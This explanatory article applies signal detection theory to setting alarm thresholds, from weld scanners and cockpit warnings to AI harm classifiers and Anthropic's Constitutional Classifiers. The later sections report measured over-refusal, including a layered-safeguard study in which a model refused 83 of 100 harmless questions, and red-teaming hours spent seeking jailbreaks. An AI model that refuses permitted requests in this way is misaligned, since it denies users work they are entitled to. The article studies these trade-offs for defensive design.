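In 1992 Swets complained that many important fields didn't appreciate even the idea of fitting a threshold to the situation, and gave the HIV blood test as one example. As Swets and colleagues explain, manufacturers chose the thresholds when the tests screened donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false alarm in blood screening wastes a pint of blood, while one in diagnosis sends a healthy person for further HIV tests. The thresholds also stayed the same for groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Even if the costs were identical for every group, the likelihood ratio that the rule requires would fall from about 3,000 in the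 group with the lowest rate to about 1 in the group with the highest.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory makes a million welds a year, and 1 in 1,000 has a hidden crack. A scanner scores each weld, with a separation of 3 between the scores of cracked and sound welds. When the alarm sounds, a worker redoes the weld. Letting a cracked weld through costs 100 times as much as redoing a sound one.

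The likelihood ratio has to exceed 999 × 1/100, or 9.99. For two equal bell curves, the matching threshold is

threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(likelihood ratio) ÷ d′ = 1.5 + 2.30 ÷ 3 = 2.27

standard deviations above the average score of a sound weld. (The 1.5 is the midpoint between the humps, where the likelihood ratio is 1.) The hit rate there is about 77 percent and the false-alarm rate about 1.2 percent, so the alarm sounds for 768 cracked welds and about 11,700 sound ones.

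The table compares this threshold with others. Costs are in units of one needless repair, so having no scanner would cost 100,000. The last column covers workers who match, and the next part of the section explains it.

| Threshold | Cracked welds flagged (of 1,000) | Sound welds flagged | PPV | Total cost if workers answer every alarm | Cracked welds stopped if workers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
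| 1.50 | 933 | 66,700 | 1.4% | 73,400 | 13 |
| 2.27 | 768 | 11,700 | 6% | 34,900 | 47 |
| 2.50 | 691 | 6,200 | 10% | 37,100 | 69 |
| 3.00 | 500 | 1,350 | 27% | 51,300 | 135 |
| 3.50 | 309 | 230 | 57% | 69,400 | 176 |
| 4.00 | 159 | 32 | 83% | 84,200 | 132 |

At the cheapest threshold, 94 percent of the alarms are false. The scanner can be set correctly and still raise this many false alarms, because a missed crack costs so much that it is worth redoing even a weld that scores exactly at the threshold, which has only a 1 percent chance of being cracked. A manager who insisted that half the alarms be real would have to raise the threshold to about 3.4, which would let through 655 cracked welds instead of 232 and nearly double the total cost.

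The rule also works well with rough estimates. Doubling or halving the cost of a miss moves the threshold by only 0.23 standard deviations, and a factory that got the ratio wrong by a factor of two would pay 6 to 8 percent more than it had to.

### When people don't answer every alarm

All this depends on workers redoing every weld the scanner flags. If they skip some, the right threshold also depends on how the share they skip changes with the PPV.

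If they answer half the alarms whatever the PPV, the scanner prevents half as much harm and causes half as many needless repairs, so the best threshold stays at 2.27. The cry-wolf effect changes the best threshold because raising the threshold makes people answer a larger share of the alarms.

Now suppose that the workers match, as most of Bliss's students did, so that the share of alarms they answer equals the share that are real. At a threshold of 2.27 they answer 6 percent of alarms, so they redo only about 5 percent of the cracked welds, even though the scanner flags 77 percent of them. The best threshold for these workers is close to 3.5. The scanner then misses more than two-thirds of the cracks, but the workers stop about 18 percent, almost four times as many as at 2.27. Compared with having no scanner, the factory saves about 4 percent of its costs at 2.27 and about 17 percent at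 3.5.

These figures are only an illustration. They assume that people match exactly and choose at random which alarms to answer, and Bliss never tested a PPV below 25 percent. Other assumptions about the workers give different thresholds:

| How workers respond | Best threshold | Cracked welds stopped (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 2.27 | 768 |
| Check 90% of alarms if at least 10% are real, otherwise none | 2.50 | 622 |
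| Answer every alarm if at least 30% are real, otherwise none | 3.06 | 476 |
| Match | 3.50 | 176 |

The 30 percent cut-off is a guess that falls between the PPVs at which Getty and colleagues saw slow and quick responses.

The row with checking assumes that a worker can X-ray a flagged weld before redoing it and that the X-ray is always right. The 10 percent cut-off is the lowest PPV at which Manzey and colleagues tested checking. With matching, a threshold of 2.50 would stop only 69 cracked welds in 1,000, one-ninth as many as with checking.

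Checking can also justify a lower threshold, because a false alarm then costs only a check. If an X-ray costs a tenth as much as a repair, a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, and the cost-based rule gives a threshold of 1.5. At that threshold, the factory would need 67,700 X-rays a year, and only 1.4 percent would find a crack. None of the experiments tested conditions close to these. Extra work easily stopped the Berlin participants from checking, so I would not count on workers to check 67,700 welds carefully.

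Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the detector and its operator as a single detection system. In their model, both observe the same process through noisy channels that share some of their noise, and the operator can confirm or reject an alarm by looking at the data. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the detector the best hit and false-alarm rates by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold doesn't give the best results for the detector and operator together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

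Their operator has independent evidence, unlike the welder in the illustration. The illustration therefore exaggerates the harm of a low threshold in jobs like air traffic control, where people can see the hazard for themselves. Shared noise also makes a check less useful. An X-ray adds little if the same smudge on a weld causes errors in both the X-ray and the scanner.

Where hazards are common, a lower threshold can work better even after accounting for how the operator responds, as it did for the student pilots Wickens and Colcombe tested.

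### Other rules in use

Organizations often choose thresholds without estimating any costs. Here is what some common rules would do at the weld factory:

| Rule | Threshold | Cracked welds flagged (of 1,000) | Sound welds flagged | PPV | Total cost if workers answer every alarm | Cracked welds stopped if workers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | 2.27 | 768 | 11,700 | 6% | 34,900 | 47 |
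| False-alarm rate fixed at 1% | 2.33 | 750 | 9,990 | 7% | 35,000 | 52 |
| Budget of 1,000 alarms a year | 3.24 | 405 | 600 | 40% | 60,100 | 164 |
| Most correct decisions | 3.80 | 211 | 72 | 75% | 78,900 | 158 |
| Fail-safe, with a 99% hit rate | 0.67 | 990 | 250,000 | 0.4% | 251,000 | 4 |

Choosing the threshold that gives the **most correct decisions** treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Swets and colleagues call this "not a very useful goal", though the makers of HIV tests seem to have followed something like it. When the hazard is rare, this rule produces a detector that hardly ever sounds.

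The organization can choose a **fixed false-alarm rate** that it will accept, and take the highest hit rate it can get at that rate. This suits an automatic safeguard whose main drawback is interrupting harmless users, and it doesn't require knowing the base rate.

That is also its weakness. The 1 percent rate works well at the factory only because it happens to give a threshold close to the cost-based one. If cracks became 100 times rarer, a scanner with the same threshold would send about 10,000 sound welds for repair to catch seven or eight cracked ones, and the factory would spend ten times as much as with no scanner.

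**An alarm budget.** A team that can handle a limited number of alarms a day may set the threshold to produce that number. The hypothetical AI company from earlier sections has 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose its reviewers can read 500 flags a day. If the classifier's scores follow the bell curves, a threshold that produces 500 flags would catch 67 of the harmful exchanges, and 13 percent of the flags would be correct. The original threshold caught 90 harmful exchanges but produced far more flags than this team could read.

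A budget protects reviewers' attention, which addresses Sorkin and Woods's concern about workload. But if harmful exchanges rose tenfold to 1,000 a day, the company would have to raise the threshold to stay within 500 flags, and the share of harmful exchanges it caught would fall from 67 to 46 percent. The cost-based rule would lower the threshold instead. On days with few harmful exchanges, a budget also has reviewers fill their quota with flags that are nearly all false.

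A budget also implies a value for catching a harmful exchange, though the company may never have stated one. The lowest-scoring flag that the reviewers read has about a 2 percent chance of being real. By stopping there, the company acts as if catching one more harmful exchange were worth about 50 reviews. If the managers think it is worth 500, they need more reviewers or a faster way to check flags.

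**Fail-safe settings.** Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, say that designers usually try to minimize misses, which is why most alarms and decision aids produce many false alarms. Designers who do this assume that false alarms do little harm and that people will keep answering them. Both assumptions failed in aviation. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and manufacturers accepted this. Officials were left asking whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was real. The Federal Aviation Administration at one point ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the devices were badly distracting pilots and controllers.

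A 2016 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer adds to the evidence that people may not relax when such an alarm is silent. They had 72 students look for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits, shown for one second. A cue then indicated whether the 3 was there, and for a small penalty the students could look again. Half thought they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the rest thought they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same for both groups.

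When the cue was prone to false alarms, students who thought they were screening for cancer often looked again, both after alarms and when the cue stayed silent. Those who thought they were sorting tissue looked again least of anyone in the study. With the other cues, what the students believed about the task made little difference. So the same threshold can lead to different behavior depending on how dangerous people think a miss would be, and a designer can't tell that from the payoffs. However, half of the images contained targets, and nobody was in any danger.

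### When a miss would be catastrophic and nobody knows how bad

For some hazards, no one knows whether a miss is a thousand or a million times as bad as a false alarm. Each factor of ten in that ratio lowers the weld threshold by 0.77 standard deviations, so going from a thousand to a million moves it from 1.5 to −0.8 and raises the false-alarm rate from 7 to 79 percent. At a million, the rule amounts to redoing nearly every weld, and the scanner's readings make little difference.

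The Federal Aviation Administration considered a detector for plastic explosives in luggage. The detector had a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Swets and colleagues cite a 1989 estimate that it would raise 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. The cost-based rule could still justify using it. If opening a bag cost $5, finding a bomb would cost $25 million, and most people would think that a fair price for saving a full airliner.

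The calculation leaves out how the person opening the bags will behave. Someone who opened 100 flagged bags every working day would find a bomb about once in 200 years, and would be very unlikely to keep searching properly.

If people answer every alarm, the best threshold keeps falling as the cost of a miss rises. But if the welders match, it stays at about 3.5 whether a miss is 100 or a million times as costly as a needless repair, because a lower threshold would stop fewer cracked welds. So when the cost of a miss is huge but unknown, it's more useful to find out how people respond than to argue about the cost. A higher estimated cost is a reason to pay for a better detector, more checking or a safeguard that acts by itself, which can all stop more hazards.

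Some cautious rules do worse. One, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is to compare only the worst outcome of each choice and ignore how likely it is. For the factory, this means comparing a missed crack with a needless repair as if they were equally likely. The threshold drops to about zero, and workers redo half of all the sound welds, which costs five times as much as having no scanner. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the general point in a paper for philosophers of science, who debate how far moral values should affect the amount of evidence scientists demand. They use signal detection theory to argue that nobody can settle this without information about the base rate.

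Estimating the cost of a miss invites criticism, so people often avoid it. Swets and colleagues note that no court has ever said how many harmless patients a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one who turns out to be violent. They reply that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure", so a decision maker who refuses to state the costs still assumes some by setting a threshold.

One can use the rule in reverse to work out the relative costs that a threshold implies. A clinic that follows up a mammogram whenever the chance of cancer is above 5 percent acts as if missing a cancer were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. Lowering the threshold to 2 percent raises that ratio to 49. In a 1986 survey of directors of AIDS counseling and testing centers, a quarter would discuss reduced life expectancy with patients whose chance of infection was above 15 percent, and half would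 wait until it was at least 95 percent. Those answers imply cost ratios about a hundredfold apart. Experts who disagree by that much may find it easier to argue about the ratio than about the threshold.

CREATE (2022), a homeland security research center at the University of Southern California, describes algorithms that help decide which airline passengers get extra screening. The same test applies to the thresholds of these algorithms and to harm classifiers that AI developers set to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. If a developer can say what share of the requests in the margin is harmful, anyone can work out how many users it is prepared to interrupt for each harmful request it stops.

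### Letting users set the threshold

Even if the best threshold depends on the place, the time and the people responding, letting each user set their own can produce widely different false-alarm rates. In the 1970s, the US Air Force sent 149 metal specimens around 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a method that uses electromagnetism. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 percent. Some bases were much better than others at telling cracked metal from uncracked metal, but the technicians also had no common threshold. Swets and colleagues found no sign in the published literature that anyone had acted on the results.

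Those technicians had no guidance about costs or base rates. People set thresholds better in experiments that provide it, but still not well. Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen published an early experiment of this kind in 1998. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues report that people who adjusted the threshold themselves performed almost as well as people whose threshold a computer kept at the optimum. But about 30 percent of the adjustments people made went in the wrong direction.

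Botzer and colleagues (2010) studied what information helps people choose a threshold. In their first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students inspected simulated products using a red or green light, and set the threshold at which the light turned red. They could change the threshold after every ten products. They knew the share of faulty products (15 or 85 percent) and the penalties for misses and false alarms, one of which was always 2.4 times the other. One group received no other information. For each threshold they considered, a second group also saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate, and a third saw the share of red lights and the share of green lights that would be right.

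Most people moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough, especially in response to costs. When false alarms replaced misses as the costlier error, the required likelihood ratio rose almost sixfold, but the students raised theirs by a factor of about 1.6 on average. None of the three kinds of information improved their adjustment.

The information did help students adjust to base rates. Those who saw what share of the lights would be right came close to the best adjustment and lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for those given no extra information. The group that saw hit rates and false-alarm rates came in between. A second experiment with 57 students had similar results.

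The students' accounts suggest why. Many said that they looked for a threshold at which one kind of light would be right about 95 percent of the time and the other at least 80 or 85 percent. This approach works if faults are common. Botzer and colleagues point out that if fewer than 1 product in 1,000 were faulty, people who used it would set an extremely high threshold and catch very few faults.

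Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, find that users react strongly to false alarms and have trouble collecting the information they need. The weld example shows how serious the second problem is. A worker who handles 100 welds a day at the cost-based threshold will see a false alarm nearly every day, a cracked weld about every ten days, and a missed crack about every six weeks. False alarms are obvious at once, but missed cracks may come to light years later in someone else's building, if at all. A worker who learns from experience will therefore keep raising the threshold.

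Botzer and colleagues conclude that designers should calculate thresholds from a model and set them automatically whenever possible. That is good advice if the model includes how people respond to the alarms. At the weld factory, a user who wanted 80 percent of the alarms to be real would choose a threshold of about 3.9, where the scanner flags only 18 percent of the cracks. If workers answer the same share of alarms as are real, they would stop 143 of every 1,000 cracked welds at that setting. That is three times as many as at the threshold given by the cost-based rule, under which the user's choice is a bad mistake. Before overruling users who have made an alarm less sensitive, a designer should find out how many of its alarms they were answering.

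## Second checks, graded warnings and other ways to make alarms more reliable

Moving the threshold can't help the hypothetical AI company's reviewers much, because raising it until half of their flags were real would miss nearly half of the harmful exchanges the classifier now catches. Achieving both a high hit rate and a high PPV requires more information about each exchange, or better use of what the classifier already measures.

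### Two detectors in series

A cascade puts detectors in series, so that the second checks only what the first flags. Suppose the company runs a second classifier on the 10,090 exchanges that the first flags each day, and it keeps 95 percent of the real flags and 1 percent of the false ones. Reviewers then receive about 86 real flags and 100 false ones, which raises the PPV from 0.9 percent to about 46 percent. The hit rate falls from 90 percent to about 86 percent (0.90 × 0.95), because the second classifier discards some of the harmful exchanges that the first flagged.

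Cazares recommends this arrangement for threat detectors prone to false alarms, and extends her made-up cargo example to show how it works. The 590 boxes that set off the cheap scanner go through a slower, more expensive one. The second scanner flags 88 of the 90 bombs among them and 25 of the 500 harmless boxes. Staff now open 113 boxes instead of 590, and 78 percent of the boxes they open contain a bomb, up from 15 percent. The whole system catches 88 percent of the bombs instead of 90 percent.

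The expensive scanner succeeds mostly because the cheap one screens the boxes first. Its false-alarm rate in the example is 5 percent, the same as the cheap scanner's. If it scanned all 10,100 boxes, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and only 16 percent of its alarms would be real. But the boxes that reach it have a base rate of 15 percent instead of 1 percent. Cazares concludes that managers shouldn't reject a detector only because its PPV is low. They can treat its alarm as "maybe a threat" and check again.

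The second classifier runs on only 1 exchange in 1,000, so one that uses 100 times as much computation per exchange as the first would increase total computation by only about 10 percent. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also includes a cascade.

Passing on only a yes or no discards part of what the original classifier measured, because an exchange that barely crossed its threshold then looks the same as one that scored far above it. If the scores of both classifiers follow bell curves and their errors are unrelated, adding the two scores (suitably weighted) for every exchange would catch about 95 harmful exchanges instead of 86, with the same 100 false flags. However, this would require running the expensive classifier on every exchange. A compromise is to lower the original classifier's threshold, so that it passes on more exchanges, and to include its score in the final decision.

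### When both detectors make the same mistakes

The weak point in the cascade calculation is the 1 percent figure. The second classifier checks the 10,000 exchanges a day that the first one flagged, such as a toxicology student's homework or a novelist's questions about poison, rather than ordinary harmless exchanges. If the two classifiers learned from similar examples, the second will wrongly flag many of these too.

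If the second classifier keeps 20 percent of the false flags, reviewers get 2,000 of them along with the 86 real ones. The PPV is then about 4 percent, which is higher than 0.9 percent but far below 46 percent.

It takes surprisingly little overlap to do this damage. For two detectors with false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the share of harmless cases that both flag is

both flag = f₁ × f₂ + r × √(f₁ × (1 − f₁) × f₂ × (1 − f₂))

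where r is the correlation between their false alarms. Suppose the second classifier would flag 1 percent of all harmless exchanges if it saw them. When r is zero, both classifiers flag 1 harmless exchange in 100,000, which makes 100 a day. When r is 0.06, they both flag 20 in 100,000, or 2,000 a day. A correlation of 0.06 would be negligible for most purposes. Here it multiplies the false flags by 20, because two unrelated classifiers would so rarely flag the same harmless exchange.

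A developer who tests the second classifier on ordinary traffic will measure the 1 percent and miss the problem. Testing it on the original classifier's false flags would reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 is plenty, since the second classifier would keep about 10 of them in the good case and 200 in the bad one.

The cargo example has the same gap. Cazares's expensive scanner clears 95 percent of the harmless boxes that the cheap one wrongly flagged, which is optimistic if both scanners measure the same property. If it cleared only half, the PPV would be 26 percent instead of 78 percent.

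A second detector is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. A chemical test after an X-ray is likely to add more information than another X-ray would. If the first classifier checked only the request, a second could check the model's answer or the earlier conversation.

Waiting is a simple form of second check. Wickens and Colcombe point out that predictions about converging planes become more reliable the longer the response is delayed. A short delay would also silence most patient-monitor alarms, as in the Kenyan newborn unit. But waiting doesn't help when a sensor has slipped off a baby's foot, because the sensor will still be off half a minute later and the second reading will also be wrong.

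### Stacks in which any filter can block

In a cascade, an exchange reaches the reviewers only if both classifiers flag it. AI developers also build stacks, in which any one filter can block a request, so that one can catch what another misses. This works, but each added filter brings more false alarms, whereas the second check in a cascade reduces them.

The table compares the arrangements for the hypothetical company, assuming that the second classifier would have a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent if it were run on all traffic, and that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated.

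| Arrangement | Harmful exchanges flagged (of 100) | Harmless exchanges flagged a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second classifier alone | 95 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Cascade (both must flag) | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Stack (either can flag) | 99.5 | 109,900 | 0.09% |

The stack misses one harmful exchange every two days, while the cascade misses about 14 a day, but the stack interrupts about 1,100 times as many harmless exchanges. Which is better depends on how much harm a miss does and what happens to a flagged exchange. The stack's false alarms matter less if a less capable model answers flagged requests than if they are refused.

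Shared false alarms ruin the cascade but slightly help the stack. If both classifiers flag the same 2,000 harmless exchanges instead of the same 100, the stack blocks 1,900 fewer exchanges, because it can block each one only once. That is a reduction of less than 2% from 109,900.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and measured false refusals. They found that adding up the safeguards' separate rates underestimates the rate for the whole stack. The safeguards were a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes that read the main model's internal activity, two detectors of unusual text, a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse, and a method that sends altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote on the results.

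The researchers then asked 100 harmless questions, written as counterparts to harmful ones, and counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer. Without any safeguards, the model refused 8 of them.

| Arrangement | False refusals (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 8 |
| Each safeguard alone | 8 to 39 |
| Questions that at least one safeguard led to refusing when tested alone | 60 |
| Predicted if the seven refused independently | 81 |
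| All seven together, measured | 83 |

The gap between 60 and the predicted 81 suggests that the safeguards reject many of the same questions. But each safeguard's rate includes the model's own refusals, so the prediction counts those refusals seven times. Counting them once lowers it to about 68, so there was less overlap than the original comparison implies.

The figure of 83 is more important. The full stack refused every question that the model had refused with any single safeguard, plus 23 that it had not refused with any of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer. Together they cause refusals that neither causes alone, and the probes read activity that the other safeguards have already altered. No formula based on the separate rates would have predicted this, so a developer has to test the assembled stack.

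On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a set for measuring excessive refusals, the stack refused 398. The model alone refused 16 percent, and adding the refusal-encouraging system prompt raised that to 86 percent, so this one safeguard caused most of the excess refusals. Five of the seven safeguards barely changed how often attacks succeeded, so much of the increase in refusals brought no added protection.

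Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than these, because both sets contain questions that resemble harmful ones. The tests also used a small model from 2023, which is a poor guide to current products. Still, Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the thresholds of four filters so that each blocked 1 percent of 805 general instructions. With one of the filters, a probe, the model refused 26 of the 100 harmless counterparts, 18 more than without it. The probe's false-alarm rate therefore depended on which harmless cases the testers chose, and was about 1 percent on the general instructions and about 18 percent on the counterparts.

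### The cost of the human stage

A human reviewer is another detector in the cascade, and usually the most expensive one. A reviewer who takes five minutes to read each flag and decide what to do, and who works eight hours a day, can handle at most 96 flags a day.

| What reaches reviewers | Flags a day | Reviewers needed | Review time per real flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the original classifier flags | 10,090 | 105 | 9.3 hours |
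| Cascade, second classifier keeps 1% of false flags | 186 | 2 | 11 minutes |
| Cascade, second classifier keeps 20% of false flags | 2,086 | 22 | 2 hours |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that reviewers read without a break. Traffic also arrives seven days a week, so if reviewers work five days a week, the company would need about 147 people without the cascade and three with it.

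The second classifier discards four or five correct flags a day that reviewers could have found. Finding them would take the other 103 reviewers and about 180 hours of reading for each extra harmful exchange. A company might think that worthwhile if a single miss could be catastrophic.

That comparison assumes that reviewers would read 10,090 flags as carefully as 186, and the experiments give little reason to expect that. If reviewers acted on the same proportion of flags as are real, they would act on fewer than one of the 90 real flags a day without the cascade and about 39 of 86 with it. A second classifier can therefore increase the number of harmful exchanges that reviewers act on, even though it discards some real flags.

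The five minutes spent on each flag matter as much as the number of flags, because halving either one halves the staff needed. Faster checks are also more attractive to operators, and Manzey and colleagues found that the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when people could check alarms and had time to spare. Cazares suggests having operators use a detector in realistic conditions before buying it. Managers can then record how many items it processes per hour (its throughput) and ask operators to rate their workload on a standard scale, such as the NASA Task Load Index.

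### Graded warnings

A binary alarm shows only whether a detector's score crossed a threshold. A graded alarm, which researchers usually call a likelihood alarm, has two or more thresholds and shows the operator how likely the hazard is. For example, it might be green below the lowest threshold, yellow for a possible hazard and red for a probable one.

The hypothetical company could do this without a second classifier. It could keep the original threshold for yellow flags and add a higher one for red flags, set so that half the red flags are real. If the scores follow the bell curves, reviewers would get about 96 red flags a day, 48 of them real, and about 10,000 yellow flags, 42 of them real. The classifier would be no better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones, but its most reliable flags would be separated from the thousands of others.

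*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) compared a four-level alarm display with a binary one while participants did a tracking task. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the four-level display did not improve tracking, but it did improve responses to the alarm when the tracking was hard. The experiment had only four participants.

Later experiments were larger. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) used the simulated chemical plant from the earlier Berlin studies, with 44 students who could not check whether an alarm was right. Thirty of every 100 containers were bad. All three alarm systems had a separation of 1.7 and the same lowest threshold, so each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43 percent of those alerts were correct.

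The binary system showed red for all 68 alerts. The three-stage system split them into 16 red alarms with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 88 percent and 52 yellow warnings with a PPV of 29 percent. The four-stage system split those 52 warnings into 18 amber ones with a PPV of 50 percent and 34 yellow ones with a PPV of 18 percent. Participants learned the true PPVs before the main session.

People with the binary alarm answered 38 of the 68 alerts. Those with three stages answered all 16 red alarms but only 12 of the 52 warnings. Those with four stages answered all the red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 yellow ones. If participants couldn't tell real alerts from false ones of the same color, the numbers work out as follows:

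| System | Alerts answered (of 68) | Bad containers repaired (of 30) | Good containers repaired needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Three-stage | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Four-stage | 29 | 20 | 9 |

The graded systems roughly halved needless repairs, a statistically significant difference. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, the more dangerous error, but with about 15 people per group, they could easily have overlooked a small real improvement like the one in the table. Graded alarms didn't help people with their other task, ordering chemicals.

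Wiczorek and Manzey had found a benefit from graded alarms in an earlier experiment with the same kinds of binary and three-stage alarms. People answered about 70 percent of binary alarms, compared with 99 percent of the graded system's red alarms and 31 percent of its warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the later study found no gain because its binary group ignored more alarms than the earlier one had, so the graded alarm had less time to save. In both experiments the cry-wolf effect moved to the warnings, where ignoring an alert is more often right.

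People with the four-stage system answered most amber alerts and treated yellow ones like green, almost as if they had a binary alarm with a higher threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues raised the possibility that the extra stages only moved people's own threshold. A binary alarm that sounded only at the amber and red stages would give 34 alarms, 23 of them real. Someone who answered all 34 would repair more bad containers than any group in the table, with 11 needless repairs.

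In a later experiment with 60 students in the same simulation, the binary alarm with the higher threshold led to fewer misses than either the binary alarm with the low threshold or the graded systems, because people answered all of its alarms. So part of the reported advantage of graded alarms comes from comparing them with a binary alarm whose threshold is so low that people ignore some of its alarms. Raising the threshold worked well here because 30 percent of the containers were bad, so a modest rise brought the PPV to 68 percent. With a hazard as rare as the hypothetical company's, raising the threshold enough to reach a similar PPV would lose far more hits.

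It is less clear how many stages are useful. *The more the better?*, another Berlin study, reported more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, and no difference between four and five.

Other tests found no benefit from grading. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots either a two-level traffic alert or a three-level one, which added a middle level for planes predicted to pass near the edge of the protected zone. In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, the graded alert led to faster responses when steering was easy and slower ones when it was hard, the opposite of what Sorkin and his co-authors reported. The binary alert had a PPV of 78 percent, so pilots had few false alarms to identify. The graded alert was also slightly worse at separating conflicts from safe passes (a d′ of 1.15 instead of 1.33, if half of the middle alerts count as alarms).

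In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, people judged signals with help from an automated aid that was right 93 percent of the time. They used its advice inefficiently, and did no better when it gave graded judgments instead of a plain yes or no. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether changing the format of an aid's advice would help people combine it with their own judgment, and found no effect. Both papers come from Flinders, so they may describe some of the same experiments.

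These null results come from tasks where people could see the evidence for themselves or where most alerts were correct. The Berlin participants had only the alarm to go on, and more than half of their alerts were false. Grading seems to help most under those conditions, which also produce a strong cry-wolf effect.

Even there, the lowest grade of warning may be useless. If people answered only 1 in 34 warnings that had an 18 percent chance of being real, the company can expect its reviewers to ignore 10,000 yellow flags that each have a 0.4 percent chance of being real. It would do better to send those flags to a second classifier than to a person.

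### Changing what people are told

In *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect* (1995), Bliss, Dunn and Fuller tried two ways of getting people to answer more alarms without changing the detector. They did this either by understating how many of the alarms were false or by making the alarms seem more urgent.

The understatement may work, at least for a while. In the first Berlin experiment, participants' estimates of the PPV predicted how often they answered, so a false belief in a higher PPV should raise compliance. But a reviewer who sees whether each flag was real will soon discover the truth. If half the flags were real, the chance of seeing ten false ones in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000. At the company's true PPV of 0.9 percent, about nine in ten reviewers would find that their first ten flags were all false.

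The false belief will last longest, and do the most harm, where people rarely learn whether an alarm was real. A nurse who thinks that half of a monitor's alarms are real may leave a sick patient to answer one that is almost certainly false, with no way of knowing that this was the wrong choice. If she finds out that the hospital misled her, she has good reason to doubt its next claim, even a true one about a better monitor.

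An organization that wants people to answer alarms with a low PPV can explain why. The company can tell reviewers that about 1 flag in 112 is real and that it still wants all of them read, because one missed exchange could do more harm than weeks of wasted reading. Accurate numbers helped in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game, but they aren't enough by themselves. The students with the binary alarm knew that 43 percent of their alerts were real and still ignored nearly half of them.

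Making alarms sound more urgent doesn't require a false statement, but if every alarm sounds urgent, people can no longer use urgency to pick out the ones that deserve it. An urgent sound therefore works better as one grade of a graded alarm. The students in Bliss's 1993 study responded only modestly to urgency. A more insistent alarm also takes attention from other work, even when it is false. Wickens and Colcombe found some evidence that spoken alerts pulled pilots away from steering as false alarms became more common.

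Telling people what set off the alarm is probably a better use of the same effort. Drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator complied with warnings whose cause they could see, even when most of those warnings were unnecessary. A harm classifier can show the cause by highlighting the passage that raised the score. This also shortens the check, since a reviewer can dismiss the flag in seconds if the passage is a line from a crime novel.

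## Measuring an AI harm classifier before fixing its threshold

The hypothetical AI company's classifier has so far had an assumed hit rate of 90 percent and an assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A real developer has to measure both rates at every threshold it might use, find out which users the false alarms affect, and decide which requests count as harmful. False alarms are fairly easy to count because harmless traffic is plentiful, but misses are much harder to count. Published figures for either error can also mean something other than they seem to, as Anthropic's reports on its own classifiers illustrate.

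### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give answers its safeguards are meant to prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks that work on nearly any question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate training examples from this list, then trained two classifiers on the examples, one to screen users' prompts and one to screen the protected model's answers as it wrote them.

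The paper's summary reports that people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a model guarded in this way, and that none found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to most of the test questions. It also reports that the classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. A reader could easily assume that one system achieved all of this, but the results come from different systems:

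| System | Weapons covered | Refusals | Attempts to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | All four kinds | About 44% of traffic | More than 3,000 hours by people |
| Improved version (2025) | All four kinds | About 1.74% of traffic | Replay of a sample of earlier attempts |
| Improved version (2025) | Chemical only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Automated attacks |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | All four kinds | 0.05% of queries | About 1,700 hours by people |

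The prototype that held up against human testers refused nearly half of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product. The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals comes from a later system that covered a narrower subject and that human testers hadn't specifically attacked. That increase was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and another sample could easily have had 14 or 24.

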